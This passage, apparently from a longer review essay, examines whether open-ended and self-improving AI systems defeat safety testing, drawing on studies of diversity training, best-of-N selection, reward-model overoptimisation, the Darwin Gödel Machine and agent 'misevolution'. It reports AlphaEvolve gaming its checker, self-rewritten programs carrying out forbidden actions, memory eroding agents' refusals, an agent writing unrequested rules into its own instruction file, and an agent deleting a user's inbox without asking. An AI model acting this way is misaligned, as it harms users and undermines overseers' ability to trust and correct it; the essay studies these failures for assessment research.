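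Researchers trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 10,000 user requests and measured the variety of their answers with NoveltyBench. Before this training, the model gave an average of 5.28 different answers out of ten. Standard reinforcement learning for quality alone reduced this to 2.08. DivPO kept it at 4.34, and DARLING raised it slightly to 5.49. DARLING also scored higher on measures of quality than the quality-only version. With the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the count rose from 2.95 to 4.26. Before training, this model recommended Amazon four times out of four to someone shopping for a leather wallet, and afterwards it suggested three different shops.

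The choice of diversity measure mattered, as it does in novelty search. When Li and colleagues measured diversity by unusual four-word sequences, a model working on mathematics problems often earned the diversity reward by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was.

These results compare a language model with and without a reward for giving different answers, but the benchmarks covered writing, variety and mathematics, and none measured safety. The reward is also weaker than a novelty objective because it compares each answer only with the seven others written at the same time. A model could earn the full reward for eight different jokes and then write the same eight the next day.

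Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, made a language model's outputs more varied without further training. They ran the model on creative instructions, such as "Surprise me", and plain ones, such as "Be precise". They then found the parameters that mattered for the creative instructions but not for the plain ones, and multiplied them by a number above 1.

In one test, six models had to name words as unrelated to each other as possible. Each model's ten most common words initially made up about a quarter of its answers on average, and altering the models cut this share by ten percentage points. People judged the altered models' ideas for using everyday objects, such as turning a book into a giant marimba, to be more original and surprising but less useful.

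The change also lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about three percentage points on average. When the researchers tried to spare the parameters that MMLU depends on, accuracy fell by a further 0.7 points. They infer that inventiveness and factual accuracy depend on some of the same parameters, though they acknowledge that their method of selecting parameters may explain the result. The change might also weaken refusals, as it did accuracy, but they reported no safety test alongside these results.

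### The study that did measure safety

Klypa and Cherednichenko measured variety and safety in the same models. They fine-tuned each of six models several times on the same examples, changing only the training rule. The standard rule, cross-entropy, penalises the model for giving a low probability to the next token in an example. One alternative, GEM, was designed to limit forgetting. Another, focal loss, gives more weight to tokens the model still gives a low probability.

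Their own rule, called TOFU, combines the two. It multiplies the size of each update by

g(p) = (1 − p)³ − 3p(1 − p)² log p

where p is the probability that the model already gives to the correct token. For a token at 90 per cent, g is about 0.004, and for a token at 20 per cent it is about 1.13. The multiplier is therefore almost 300 times as large for the less expected token, which makes rare patterns in the examples less likely to go to waste. With TOFU, the number of different answers out of ten on NoveltyBench rose from 6.5 to 7.9 for Qwen-3 and from 5.8 to 7.5 for Phi-4.

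The safety test used 100 harmful requests from a collection called Malicious Instruct and another 100 from HarmBench, with ten answers to each. Any answer that was not a refusal counted as a failure. Four of the six models had little protection to begin with and failed 86 to 98 per cent of the time under every rule, so they had little room to get worse. Only Qwen-3 and Phi-4, whose developers had trained them for safety, could show a clear rise in failures. The table gives their failure rates in per cent.

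| Training rule | Qwen-3, Malicious Instruct | Phi-4, Malicious Instruct | Qwen-3, HarmBench | Phi-4, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.4 | 49.3 | 82.2 | 79.4 |
| Focal loss | 54.3 | 52.8 | 79.2 | 81.2 |
| GEM | 61.9 | 56.7 | 83.4 | 82.2 |
| TOFU | 56.8 | 52.4 | 79.5 | 81.7 |

On Malicious Instruct, TOFU's failure rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than cross-entropy's for Qwen-3 and 3.1 points higher for Phi-4. These results do not quite support Klypa and Cherednichenko's conclusion that TOFU does not make the safer models more likely to comply with harmful requests. However, the rises may be noise, because each figure is based on 1,000 answers, and even if those were all independent, differences of about two points would often arise by chance.

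GEM's rises of more than seven points are harder to dismiss. But GEM produced slightly less variety than TOFU in both models, so the damage did not simply grow with variety. The method a developer uses to raise variety may matter more than the size of the increase. These models were also unsafe to begin with, with failure rates near 50 and 80 per cent under the standard rule.

More variety might even help with safety. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) compares three strengths of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Fairly light fine-tuning led to the best balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The researchers attribute this to the model's answers staying more varied, which left a wider range of answers for reinforcement learning to build on. But stronger fine-tuning changes much more than variety, so the comparison cannot establish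 that variety was the cause.

### Whether these tests could find a new kind of harm

Malicious Instruct and HarmBench consist of requests that people had already recognised as harmful. They can show whether extra variety weakens a model's refusals, but they could not have found a harm that nobody had described, because they contain no innocent requests to which a more varied model might give a dangerous answer. If the recipe program answered an ordinary request by suggesting hanging raw sausages in the cellar, neither test would detect it.

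An evaluator could instead collect a varied model's answers to ordinary requests and have a program check them for failures, but the program would need to recognise kinds of failure that were absent from its training. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tests whether training such programs on a wider range of failures helps them catch other kinds. The wider training reliably improved detection of scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, but it made little difference for some other kinds of failure and worsened detection of others. For now, people would still have to read at least a sample of the answers.

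### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have compared one model with and without a novelty objective, using the same safety tests and amount of computing. Li and colleagues trained versions of one model with and without a reward for variety, but did not test their safety. Klypa and Cherednichenko tested safety, but their training rules never compare an output with earlier ones. Neither experiment kept an archive of past outputs, so neither could show what happens as a system moves away from them.

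A direct test would give two copies of a model the same tools and computing budget. One would work normally, and the other would also have to produce things unlike anything in its archive. Evaluators would test each copy's first thousand outputs, predict how often later outputs would be harmful, and then check the later outputs. As part of that check, people would read some of them for harms that no test described. If the predictions failed much sooner for the copy with the archive, that would be strong evidence for the view that open-ended systems pose a special problem for assessment. If they held up equally well for both, the novelty objective would have made little difference to assessment, at least for the kind of output tested.

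## Search and training toward a goal also reach untested outputs

A system can produce outputs unlike those tested even when it isn't rewarded for novelty. Developers often have a language model write many candidate answers and use a program to keep the one that scores best. The combined system then regularly produces outputs that the model alone would almost never produce. If searching for good outputs leads to untested ones as readily as searching for new outputs does, the special-problem view needs another way to distinguish open-ended systems.

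### Repeated sampling with a checker

Suppose a language model solves a hard problem once in a million tries on average. A tester who samples 1,000 answers will almost certainly see no solution, so she will probably report that the model cannot solve it. But a million independent tries have about a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one solution.

If the million answers went to a million different people, almost everyone would get a wrong one. If they all go through a checker that discards the failures, one person can receive the solution. The same applies when the problem is to write a working computer virus and the checker is a spare computer to test it on.

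Google DeepMind's FunSearch pairs a language model with a checker. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe how it works:

1. A person writes a program that scores solutions to a problem, along with a simple first attempt at solving it.
2. FunSearch gives the language model two earlier attempts, favouring those with high scores, and the model writes a new one.
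3. A computer runs the new attempt. FunSearch discards it if it takes too long or gives an invalid answer, and otherwise stores it with its score.
4. FunSearch returns to step 2.

The language model, Codey, stays the same throughout. The researchers used FunSearch on the cap set problem. The problem is to find the largest set of points in an n-dimensional grid, with three positions along each dimension, such that no three points lie on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than any previously known. Their results took on the order of a million samples from Codey.

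Nobody could have learned this by testing Codey on its own. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) describes a comparison on a related problem. The researchers repeatedly gave Codey only the original request and kept the best result. None of five runs found the complete solution this way, while FunSearch found it in two runs out of five, after about two million programs. Even a tester who sampled Codey two million times would probably have underestimated what FunSearch could do with it.

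FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, uses stronger language models and rewrites whole files of code instead of one short function. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system needs thousands of samples, while FunSearch needed millions. The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in 56 years on a method that needs 49. Tested on more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75 per cent of them and beat that result in about 20 per cent.

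AlphaEvolve also makes reading the language model's outputs less informative. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) mostly had the model write programs that search for solutions, rather than the solutions themselves. Each program might run for 100 seconds and try millions of candidates. An evaluator could read everything the model wrote and still not see the object that the system found.

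Small changes to the instructions mattered too. On one problem, AlphaEvolve got only mediocre results until the researchers told it that a better construction of a certain size was possible. It then improved immediately and eventually found several constructions of that size. An evaluator who had tested it without the hint would have underestimated what it could do.

In these systems, people still design the loop that selects which attempts to show the model next. *AgentDiscover* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent takes over that job and runs the whole search, while a checker only scores the results.

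### How far selection can move outputs

An evaluator can put an upper limit on how much simple selection raises the chance of an output. If a program picks one of N independent candidates, an output can be picked only if it is among the N, and the chance of that is at most N times its chance in a single draw. The same limit applies to any kind of output.

Suppose an evaluator tests three million ordinary answers and finds them all harmless. By the rule of three, at most about one in a million ordinary answers is harmful. For a system that picks the best of 1,000 answers, the limit is 1,000 times higher, so at most about one in 1,000 of its answers will be harmful. If she had tested only 1,000 answers, the limit would be 0.3 per cent for ordinary answers and 300 per cent for the selected ones, so her test would not limit how often the selected answers could be harmful.

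This limit holds whatever the program selects for. When the recipe program served the strangest of 50 recipes, harmful dinners rose from 1 per cent to 39.5 per cent in the worst case, just under the limit of 50 per cent. Harmful dinners could be just as common if the program picked the tastiest of 50 and the tastiest recipes were the harmful ones. Selecting for novelty is more likely to favour outputs unlike those tested, because it rewards difference, but it can't make them any more common than selecting for another quality could.

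Researchers usually measure such a shift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For each selected output, they take the logarithm of how many times likelier selection has made it, and then average over the selected outputs. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and each nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7. For the best of N, the shift is at most

log N − (N − 1)/N

which is 5.9 nats for N = 1,000. On average, in this logarithmic sense, selection has made the chosen outputs about 370 times as likely.

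If an output scores higher than a share u of the model's ordinary outputs, selecting the best of N outputs multiplies its probability by N × uᴺ⁻¹. With N = 1,000, an output better than 99.9 per cent of the others becomes about 370 times more likely. One better than only 99 per cent becomes about 23 times less likely, because another output nearly always scores higher. More than 99 per cent of selected outputs come from the top half per cent of ordinary ones. A tester who read 1,000 ordinary outputs would see about five that score this high.

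Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers had treated as exact for years, is only an upper limit. In their example, a model gives two answers equally often and the checker prefers one of them. Drawing more candidates can only raise the preferred answer's probability from 50 per cent to nearly 100, a shift of at most 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to repeat itself among the N candidates. A language model that keeps recommending the same wallet shop will therefore shift much less than the formula gives.

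The evaluator can also remedy this fairly simply by testing the selected outputs instead of the ordinary ones. As long as the model, the checker, N and the requests stay the same, the distribution of selected outputs does too, and the rule of three applies to them directly. The drawback is that this requires much more sampling, since 1,000 tests with N = 1,000 take a million draws.

Reinforcement learning toward a goal can also change a model's outputs substantially, but developers normally finish it before release, so evaluators can again test the resulting model. Assessment is harder when the search begins after testing. This difficulty applies equally to a program with a novelty objective and an archive and to FunSearch, where every good attempt changes the model's later inputs.

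### When the checker is wrong

A mathematical checker can be exactly right, but most checkers are imperfect. Developers who want helpful answers often use a reward model, a program trained on people's comparisons of answers to predict which one they would prefer. The harder a system searches for high scores, the more it selects answers that the reward model overrates.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used the scores of a large reward model instead and called these the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, to imitate the large one. Then they optimised a language model's answers for a proxy's score and recorded how the gold reward changed.

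They wrote d for the square root of the KL shift, and α and β for constants that depend on the proxy. When they picked the best of N answers, the gain in gold reward was

d × (α − βd)

At first the gain grows with d. It peaks at d = α/2β and then falls, as further search mostly finds the proxy's mistakes. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain looks like this:

| Candidates (N) | Shift in nats | d | Gain in gold reward |
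|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

For reinforcement learning, the formula was d × (α − β log d), which also rises and then falls as d increases. Larger proxies made fewer damaging mistakes, and β changed smoothly with proxy size.

Gao and his co-authors chose the best-of-N formula using searches of up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the result of a 60,000-candidate search well. They could therefore forecast how an imperfect checker would perform far beyond the range they had examined, without predicting any individual answer. This is encouraging for assessment in advance, because the larger search had moved about 10 nats from the model's ordinary outputs.

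But an evaluator cannot apply such a forecast made for one method to another, because reinforcement learning increased KL far more than best-of-N did for the same improvement. Some changes to a model increase KL without affecting either reward, and a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour greatly while barely increasing KL. A limit on KL alone is therefore a poor guarantee of safety.

Later researchers found the same pattern in some newer training methods, which learn directly from people's comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold reward. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

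Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much search a given amount of preference data can support. In their mathematical model, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons that the proxy learned from and K is the allowed shift in nats. Once K passes roughly log M, further search brings no benefit and may do harm. Since K is itself roughly log N, a developer who wants to choose among twice as many candidates needs about twice as many comparisons.

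They tested the part about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 candidates. The peak gain followed √log M closely. For their smallest proxy, though, log M fitted almost as well, explaining 99.0 per cent of the variation against 99.2 per cent for √log M, so the experiment does not settle the exact form. It does rule out gains that rise in proportion to the data.

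All these experiments used a program or another language model to measure how good the answers were. A falling gold reward means that answers got worse, not that they became dangerous. A checker for harm would probably make the same kind of error, but the constants could be quite different.

### Error bars on designed proteins

Protein design is a clear example of the evaluator's problem. Suppose an engineer wants a protein that glows brightly. She measures the brightness of a few hundred proteins, trains a program to predict brightness from sequence, and searches for a new sequence with a high prediction. Making and measuring the new protein is expensive, so she wants to know beforehand how far to trust the prediction.

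She cannot rely on the program's average error on the proteins she measured, because her search favours sequences unlike those proteins, especially ones whose brightness the program overestimates. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* warns of the same problem in drug discovery, where a program whose confidence was appropriate for familiar chemicals can become overconfident about new ones.

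Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, worked out a correction. Their method builds on conformal prediction, which turns past errors into error bars. To decide whether some brightness is plausible for the new protein, the method assumes for a moment that it is the true value and computes the prediction's error. It keeps the value if that error is not unusually large next to the errors on the measured proteins. The correction gives each of those errors a weight:

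weight = (chance that the design procedure picks this protein) / (chance that the original sampling picked it)

Suppose she has measured 100 proteins. The program's error was 1 unit for 95 of them and 3 units for the five strangest. Without weights, the 90 per cent error bars would be plus or minus 1 unit. Now suppose her search is 20 times as likely as the original sampling to pick proteins like the strange five. Each of those five errors then gets a weight of 20, for a total of 100, compared with 95 for all the others, and the error bars widen to plus or minus 3 units.

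The new protein has a weight too, because its own error is still unknown. If her search is 25 times as likely to pick the strange kind, instead of 20, this unknown error makes up just over a tenth of the total weight. A 90 per cent guarantee is then impossible to give with any finite error bar. (The figures are invented, and the full method recalculates the weights for each protein and each assumed value.)

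Fannjiang and colleagues proved that the method's corrected error bars contain the true value at least as often as stated, for any prediction program and any number of measurements. This guarantee holds on average over many repetitions, not for each particular protein.

The proof holds only if the relation between sequence and brightness stays the same and the original sampling had some chance of picking anything the search might pick. The engineer must also know both sets of probabilities, which she often can because she chose both procedures. When she has no formula for her search, she can estimate its probabilities by running it many times on a computer.

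This proof holds whether or not the search aims at brightness. An engineer searching for the strangest protein could use the same weights, provided she could calculate them. Goal-directed search and novelty search therefore both invalidate the ordinary error bars, and the same correction can fix both, though the bars get wider the further the search goes. They will usually widen sooner with a novelty objective. Such a search may also reach proteins that the original sampling could never have produced, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

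### Predicting the result but not the steps

Defenders of the special-problem view can accept all this and still see an important difference. A weak chess player cannot predict a strong chess program's moves, because if she could, she would play as well as it does. But she can be almost certain that it will win. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. An observer who knows a system's goal, and knows that the system is good at reaching it, can predict the result without predicting the steps.

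Sheth and colleagues rely on a similar idea. They argue that a fixed reward at least gives an evaluator reason to expect behaviour that earns a high reward over behaviour that earns a low one. In their view, open-ended AI has no such stabilising objective, so the evaluator lacks even that reason.

The argument has some force, because predicting that a program will win rules out most possible games, while predicting that its next output will differ from earlier ones rules out almost nothing except what the evaluator has already seen. But a prediction of success is only as good as the evidence that the system can reach its goal. In one task, FunSearch had to pack items into as few boxes as possible as they arrived. Its supplement reports that it beat the two standard methods in all ten runs, so an evaluator could confidently predict another success. The supplement also reports that FunSearch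 found the record cap set in only 4 of 140 runs, so knowing the goal would have been little help in predicting whether the next run would succeed.

Systems can also meet the goal in unintended ways, which researchers call specification gaming. Georgiev and colleagues observed this in AlphaEvolve and called it the "cheating phenomenon". Some problems required a quantity to be positive everywhere, but a computer can check only finitely many points, so a search can score well with a solution that is positive at every checked point and negative in between. When AlphaEvolve's checker relied on a cheap language model, AlphaEvolve exploited that model's mistakes.

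In these cases the evaluator correctly predicts a high score, but the prediction doesn't help her. Chess programs make the argument look stronger than it is, because checkmate is all that anyone means by winning at chess. Most goals are proxies for something else. In the experiments by Gao and his co-authors, the proxy reward could keep rising after the gold reward had begun to fall.

A goal may also leave out whatever makes an output dangerous. The engineer who searches for a bright protein can expect to find one, but she can't tell from its brightness alone whether it is poisonous. To judge its safety, she would need to know what else bright proteins tend to do, or test for poison separately.

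Still, an evaluator who knows the goal and the checker can look for gaps between them before the search starts, and can expect a strong search to find any she overlooks. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that people who use AlphaEvolve need carefully designed, robust checkers. An evaluator who knows how a system measures novelty can do much the same.

### Open-ended systems with a goal

AlphaGo had a fixed goal, to win, yet Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended. This contradicts the reply from those who see open-ended systems as a special problem, which assumes that such systems have no fixed goal. Hughes and colleagues treat the successive versions of AlphaGo during training as its outputs, each with its own way of playing. People who study these versions win more often against AlphaGo, so people can learn from them, but later versions can still beat those people.

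Hughes and colleagues classify programs that learned chess, the war game StarCraft II and the negotiation game Diplomacy as open-ended. Each program improved by playing against itself. They also list FunSearch's mathematical results among the achievements of open-ended systems, although FunSearch selects programs by their scores. It maintains separate populations of programs to preserve variety, but only as a means to higher scores.

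This is a problem for Sheth and colleagues, who adopt Hughes and colleagues' definition but deny that open-ended systems have a fixed objective. They could limit their claim to open-ended systems without a goal, but those systems would then be hard to assess because they lack a goal rather than because they are open-ended. Before AlphaGo was trained, an evaluator could have predicted that its later versions would generally beat earlier ones.

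## Systems that build on their own earlier outputs

Test results for a system that stores its outputs and builds on them can become outdated even if nobody asks it for anything new, because it starts each job from where the last one ended. By contrast, picking the best of 1,000 answers from a fixed model starts afresh with every request.

### How a test result goes out of date

Suppose the recipe program invents a garlic oil, and the food inspector tests a fresh jar and finds it wholesome. The program then goes on as follows:

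1. It stores the oil in its archive as an ingredient.
2. A later recipe starts from the stored oil and leaves it on a shelf for a week to deepen the flavour.
3. The program stores the aged oil too, and makes a salad dressing from it.

Garlic kept in oil at room temperature can grow the bacteria that cause botulism. The inspector was right about the fresh oil, but her test provides very little information about the dressing.

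Suppose each stored change has a 5 per cent chance of breaking something that the first test relied on, and no later change repairs it. The chance that the first result still holds is about 60 per cent after ten changes (0.95¹⁰) and about 8 per cent after 50. If the inspector retests after every ten changes, finds every fault and has it repaired, the chance never drops below about 60 per cent.

### Programs that rewrite their own code

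Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that accumulates changes to itself. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that would change its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible, so the Darwin version tries changes and tests the results. It begins with one coding agent, which is a language model plus software that lets it run commands and edit files, and repeats these steps:

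1. Choose an agent from the archive, favouring agents that score well on programming tasks and have few descendants.
2. Have that agent read the records of its own attempts, propose an improvement and write it into its own code.
3. Test the new agent on programming tasks.
4. Add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The language model stays the same, and only the software around it changes. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a set of real software repair tasks, compared with 20 per cent for the original. The improvements included better editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts and having a model choose among them.

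An evaluator who had tested only the original agent would have underestimated its descendants, even with a newer language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 per cent of the tasks, no better than with the older model, while the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent.

An assessor could not safely ignore the weaker agents in the archive, because two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents. A version of the system that kept no archive and always built on the latest agent did worse than the full system.

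The researchers ran everything in isolation with time limits and found no harmful behaviour. They warn that if the programming tasks leave out properties such as safety, the loop could amplify misalignment over successive generations. But the scores measured programming ability, so they cannot be used to tell whether misalignment is growing.

Later systems leave less time for testing. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. Because the changes happen during the task, there is no gap between versions for testing.

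### A rule that came after the tests

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how such changes affect safety. It tested small programs that decide whether to carry out protected actions, such as reading a private record. Language models repeatedly rewrote these programs to make them run more efficiently while still obeying all the rules. The researchers recorded each program's actions independently of what it reported, and a program that refused everything did not count as correct.

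The shortcut that caused most of the trouble is like one a doorkeeper might use. Phoning head office to ask whether a visitor may come in costs him 12 units, while reading the number on her pass costs one. To save money, he phones once, writes down the answer, and phones again only if the number has changed. This works as long as head office issues a new number whenever it withdraws permission.

Then the company lets contractors admit subcontractors. When it dismisses a contractor, his subcontractors lose their permission too, but the numbers on their passes stay the same. A doorkeeper who doesn't phone to check numbers he recognizes will keep letting them in, although he would turn them away if he phoned every time.

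In the experiment, three language models each produced 24 series of program rewrites. Each new version had to pass every test. After four generations, the researchers introduced a new dependency of this kind, which none of the tests had covered. 22 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 24 latest programs then carried out forbidden actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to fail at permitted work instead, and Qwen3 Coder's stayed correct. All 72 unoptimised originals, which checked permission on every request, also stayed correct.

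Neither the new rule nor the rewriting can explain the failures alone. The original programs faced the same rule, and the rewritten programs had passed every test before it took effect. Each round of optimisation could add an assumption that happened to be true, and the tests could not show how much now depended on it.

A good record under fixed rules was also a poor guide to how a model would perform when the rules changed. In separate experiments where the rules never changed, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs were correct at all 792 recorded points, while Qwen3 Coder's were unsafe at some point in 45 of 66 histories. The tasks were different, so the comparison is loose, but an evaluator relying on these results would have wrongly trusted GPT-5.6 Sol over Qwen3 Coder.

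The failure was unanticipated, but she could have assessed the risk beforehand without predicting the new rule. By comparing an optimised program's code with the original, she could have seen that only the optimised version relied on the pass number, and asked for a new test whenever the permission system changed.

### What retesting achieved

After the researchers added the new rule to the tests, the unsafe programs were easy to repair. Systems that kept editing the current program and checked each version against the new tests had no unsafe programs from the next generation onwards. Systems that chose from an archive by stored scores kept all 22 unsafe programs in use for the remaining six generations, because the programs' old scores were still high. In 123 of the 132 unsafe selections, a new program that passed the tests was already available.

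When the system retested only the programs it used as starting points for editing, all 22 stayed in use. Retesting the program that was about to run removed all 22, according to the new tests, and increased the amount of testing by 23 per cent.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with archive software from the Darwin Gödel Machine and from OpenEvolve, an open-source program for evolving code. GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 4.5 produced 48 histories, and the new rule took effect after the eighth edit. After the twentieth edit, the researchers split each history into two branches, keeping the stored scores in one and rescoring the whole archive in the other. The table shows the programs in use after 60 edits. The models never saw the independent tests, which combined events in ways that the original tests did not.

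| Of 48 programs | Stored scores | Refreshed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe on the original tests | 22 | 0 |
| Fully correct on the original tests | 7 | 48 |
| Unsafe on the independent tests | 25 | 3 |
| Fully correct on the independent tests | 6 | 43 |

All 22 unsafe programs came from GPT-5.6 Sol, and every affected archive contained a correct replacement. In one history, the system was still using a program from the third edit at the hundredth, although that program's true score had fallen to zero and correct programs had existed since the ninth. In a test on Casbin, a real permission-checking library, relying on stored scores left 12 of 24 programs unsafe. Those failures occurred with Sonnet 4.5, so the problem is not limited to one model.

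The three programs that remained unsafe show that retesting can miss faults the tests don't cover. One stored a separate decision for each request but only a single version number for all of them. Checking request A updated that number, which made an outdated decision about request B look current. The original tests never mixed requests in that order.

Some systems keep running a program that has failed testing if every proposed replacement fails too. In one follow-up, this explained all 346 unsafe programs in use after full testing began. Going back to the original program, or pausing until a program passes, avoids the problem.

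Failed programs also made poor starting points for three of the weaker models, which tried to repair 42 of them over six generations. When the models edited the failed code, 14 programs were still unsafe at the end, compared with one when they edited the original code instead. The starting point made almost no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 4.5, so this problem may fade as models improve.

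Programs still became more efficient under full testing. In the main experiment, with 288 histories and no new rule, programs that faced every test from the start all ended fully correct and took 43 per cent less computation to run than the originals. Programs that faced only half the tests for the first three generations took 61 per cent less, but only 193 of them ended fully correct. The tests themselves used more computation than the programs saved if each version did just one batch of work before the next replaced it. With 100 batches per version, the total computation, including tests, was 63 per cent of the original's.

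These were small programs in an artificial setting, and the researchers supplied a correct original and reliable tests, which a real developer may lack. A trial with customer-service agents for airlines and shops found no deterioration. Before the rewriting began, the agents proposed a change after the customer had withdrawn permission for it 63 times out of 672. After six generations, they did so 57 times out of 672.

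### Memory, tools and workflows

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for harm that arises as agents build on their own earlier outputs, without anyone changing the rules from outside. They call this misevolution and studied agents that retrain their own model, keep notes in memory, write their own tools or rearrange their own workflow.

In one experiment, a coding agent built on the large model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through ordinary software repairs for three rounds and stored the strategies it learned. The researchers then asked it for harmful code, with and without access to the stored strategies. In another experiment, a program spent 20 rounds improving the workflow of an agent that solves programming exercises. The table gives the results, including those with a short reminder added, such as telling the agent to treat its memories as references only.

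| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused harmful requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Carried out harmful requests | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused harmful requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Carried out harmful requests | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The improved workflow looked harmless. The model wrote three solutions and then combined them or chose among them. This final step tended to favor the most detailed solution, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous. Picking the best of several answers has the same effect, but here the system adopted the method by itself, after any test of the original workflow.

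The researchers examined several models that retrain themselves on programming or planning problems of their own making. All became less safe, even when the problems contained nothing openly harmful. The decline was gradual in two models that they checked every ten steps over 200 steps of training. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its rate before it retrained itself.

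In agents with memory, the change could be sudden. A simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. By round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with high ratings, and its safety collapsed. An evaluator could have extrapolated the gradual decline of the retrained models, but could not have predicted this collapse from the first 50 rounds. The researchers used only ten test questions at each check of this agent, so the exact course of the collapse is uncertain.

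The evidence on tools is harder to interpret. Researchers tested each of eight models on 25 pairs of tasks, in which a tool written for a harmless first task could be dangerous when reused in the second. The models acted unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average. In many of these cases, the stored tool was sound but the agent used it carelessly, which can also happen when an agent does not build up its own tools. The agents were also bad at spotting malicious code in tools from the internet. The best model refused 7 per cent of the malicious tools, and 69 per cent once the researchers told it to consider safety. This improvement suggests the model could often recognise malicious code but did not check for it.

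### Instructions that agents write for themselves

Some agents can also edit the instructions that govern them. OpenClaw, a popular program for running personal AI agents, keeps these in plain text files, including one called SOUL.md. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, the agent can change any of the files, and the software gives SOUL.md to the language model before the model starts work. A sentence that the agent adds to SOUL.md can therefore influence everything it does later. In *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, a user reports that an agent had been updating seven such files by itself, and had written rules for the user's decisions that nobody had given it.

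Sheth and colleagues cite a case in which an OpenClaw agent added instructions to SOUL.md every night, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Their source is a vendor's web page, and nobody appears to have confirmed the story. They also mention 512 security flaws in a public collection of add-ons for these agents, but Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched* attributes those flaws to OpenClaw itself. In either case, ordinary software flaws are weak evidence about what happens when a system builds on its own earlier outputs.

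The deleted emails are better documented, though every account relies on that of the user, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that her agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. In a post that Simon Willison quoted on his weblog, Yue explained that her real inbox overfilled the agent's working memory, so it lost her instruction to ask first. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only a reported attempt to delete emails.

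Her weeks of testing were careful by most people's standards, but the inbox she used was too small to fill the agent's memory. The danger in this case came from what the agent lost from memory as its work accumulated. Running more short tests would not have revealed the problem, though a longer test might have.

### What a novelty objective would add

In all the experiments on accumulation, the systems were trying to solve tasks, raise scores or cut costs. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, which its makers call open-ended, favours agents it has seldom built on but does not reward them for behaving differently. So test results can go out of date without any search for novelty, and the special-problem view is wrong that only novelty steadily moves a system away from what was tested. This supports the shared-problem view less than it might seem, because that view attributes the difficulty to unanticipated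 outputs. A chatbot that never changes can produce such outputs every day without its test results going out of date in this way.

A novelty objective could still make assessment harder, because a system that must keep producing something different must also be retested indefinitely. A system that looks for the most efficient correct program may instead find one and stop, and a single thorough test then stays valid until the rules change.

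Retesting also worked well in the authorisation experiments because every program had the same task, so tests that suited the first version still suited the hundredth. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that a future version of their system might develop new tasks alongside its agents, which they regard as closer to true open-endedness. An evaluator would then have to write tests for tasks that did not exist when the evaluation began.

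But variety can also help a system recover. Refreshing the scores worked immediately because the archives already held correct alternatives, and an archive of unusual programs may be more likely to contain one that is still acceptable under a new rule. Nobody appears to have measured which effect is larger. The authorisation experiment could fairly easily be adapted so that, among the programs that pass the tests, the system keeps the one least like its predecessors instead of the one that uses the fewest resources. If the new rule then made more of the kept programs unsafe than in the original experiment, novelty would be adding to the harm from accumulation.

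### Chatbots that remember

A language model that keeps notes about its users already accumulates its own outputs. Sheth and colleagues expect the risks to be smaller for such models, but three rounds of note-taking cut the coding agent's refusals by almost half.

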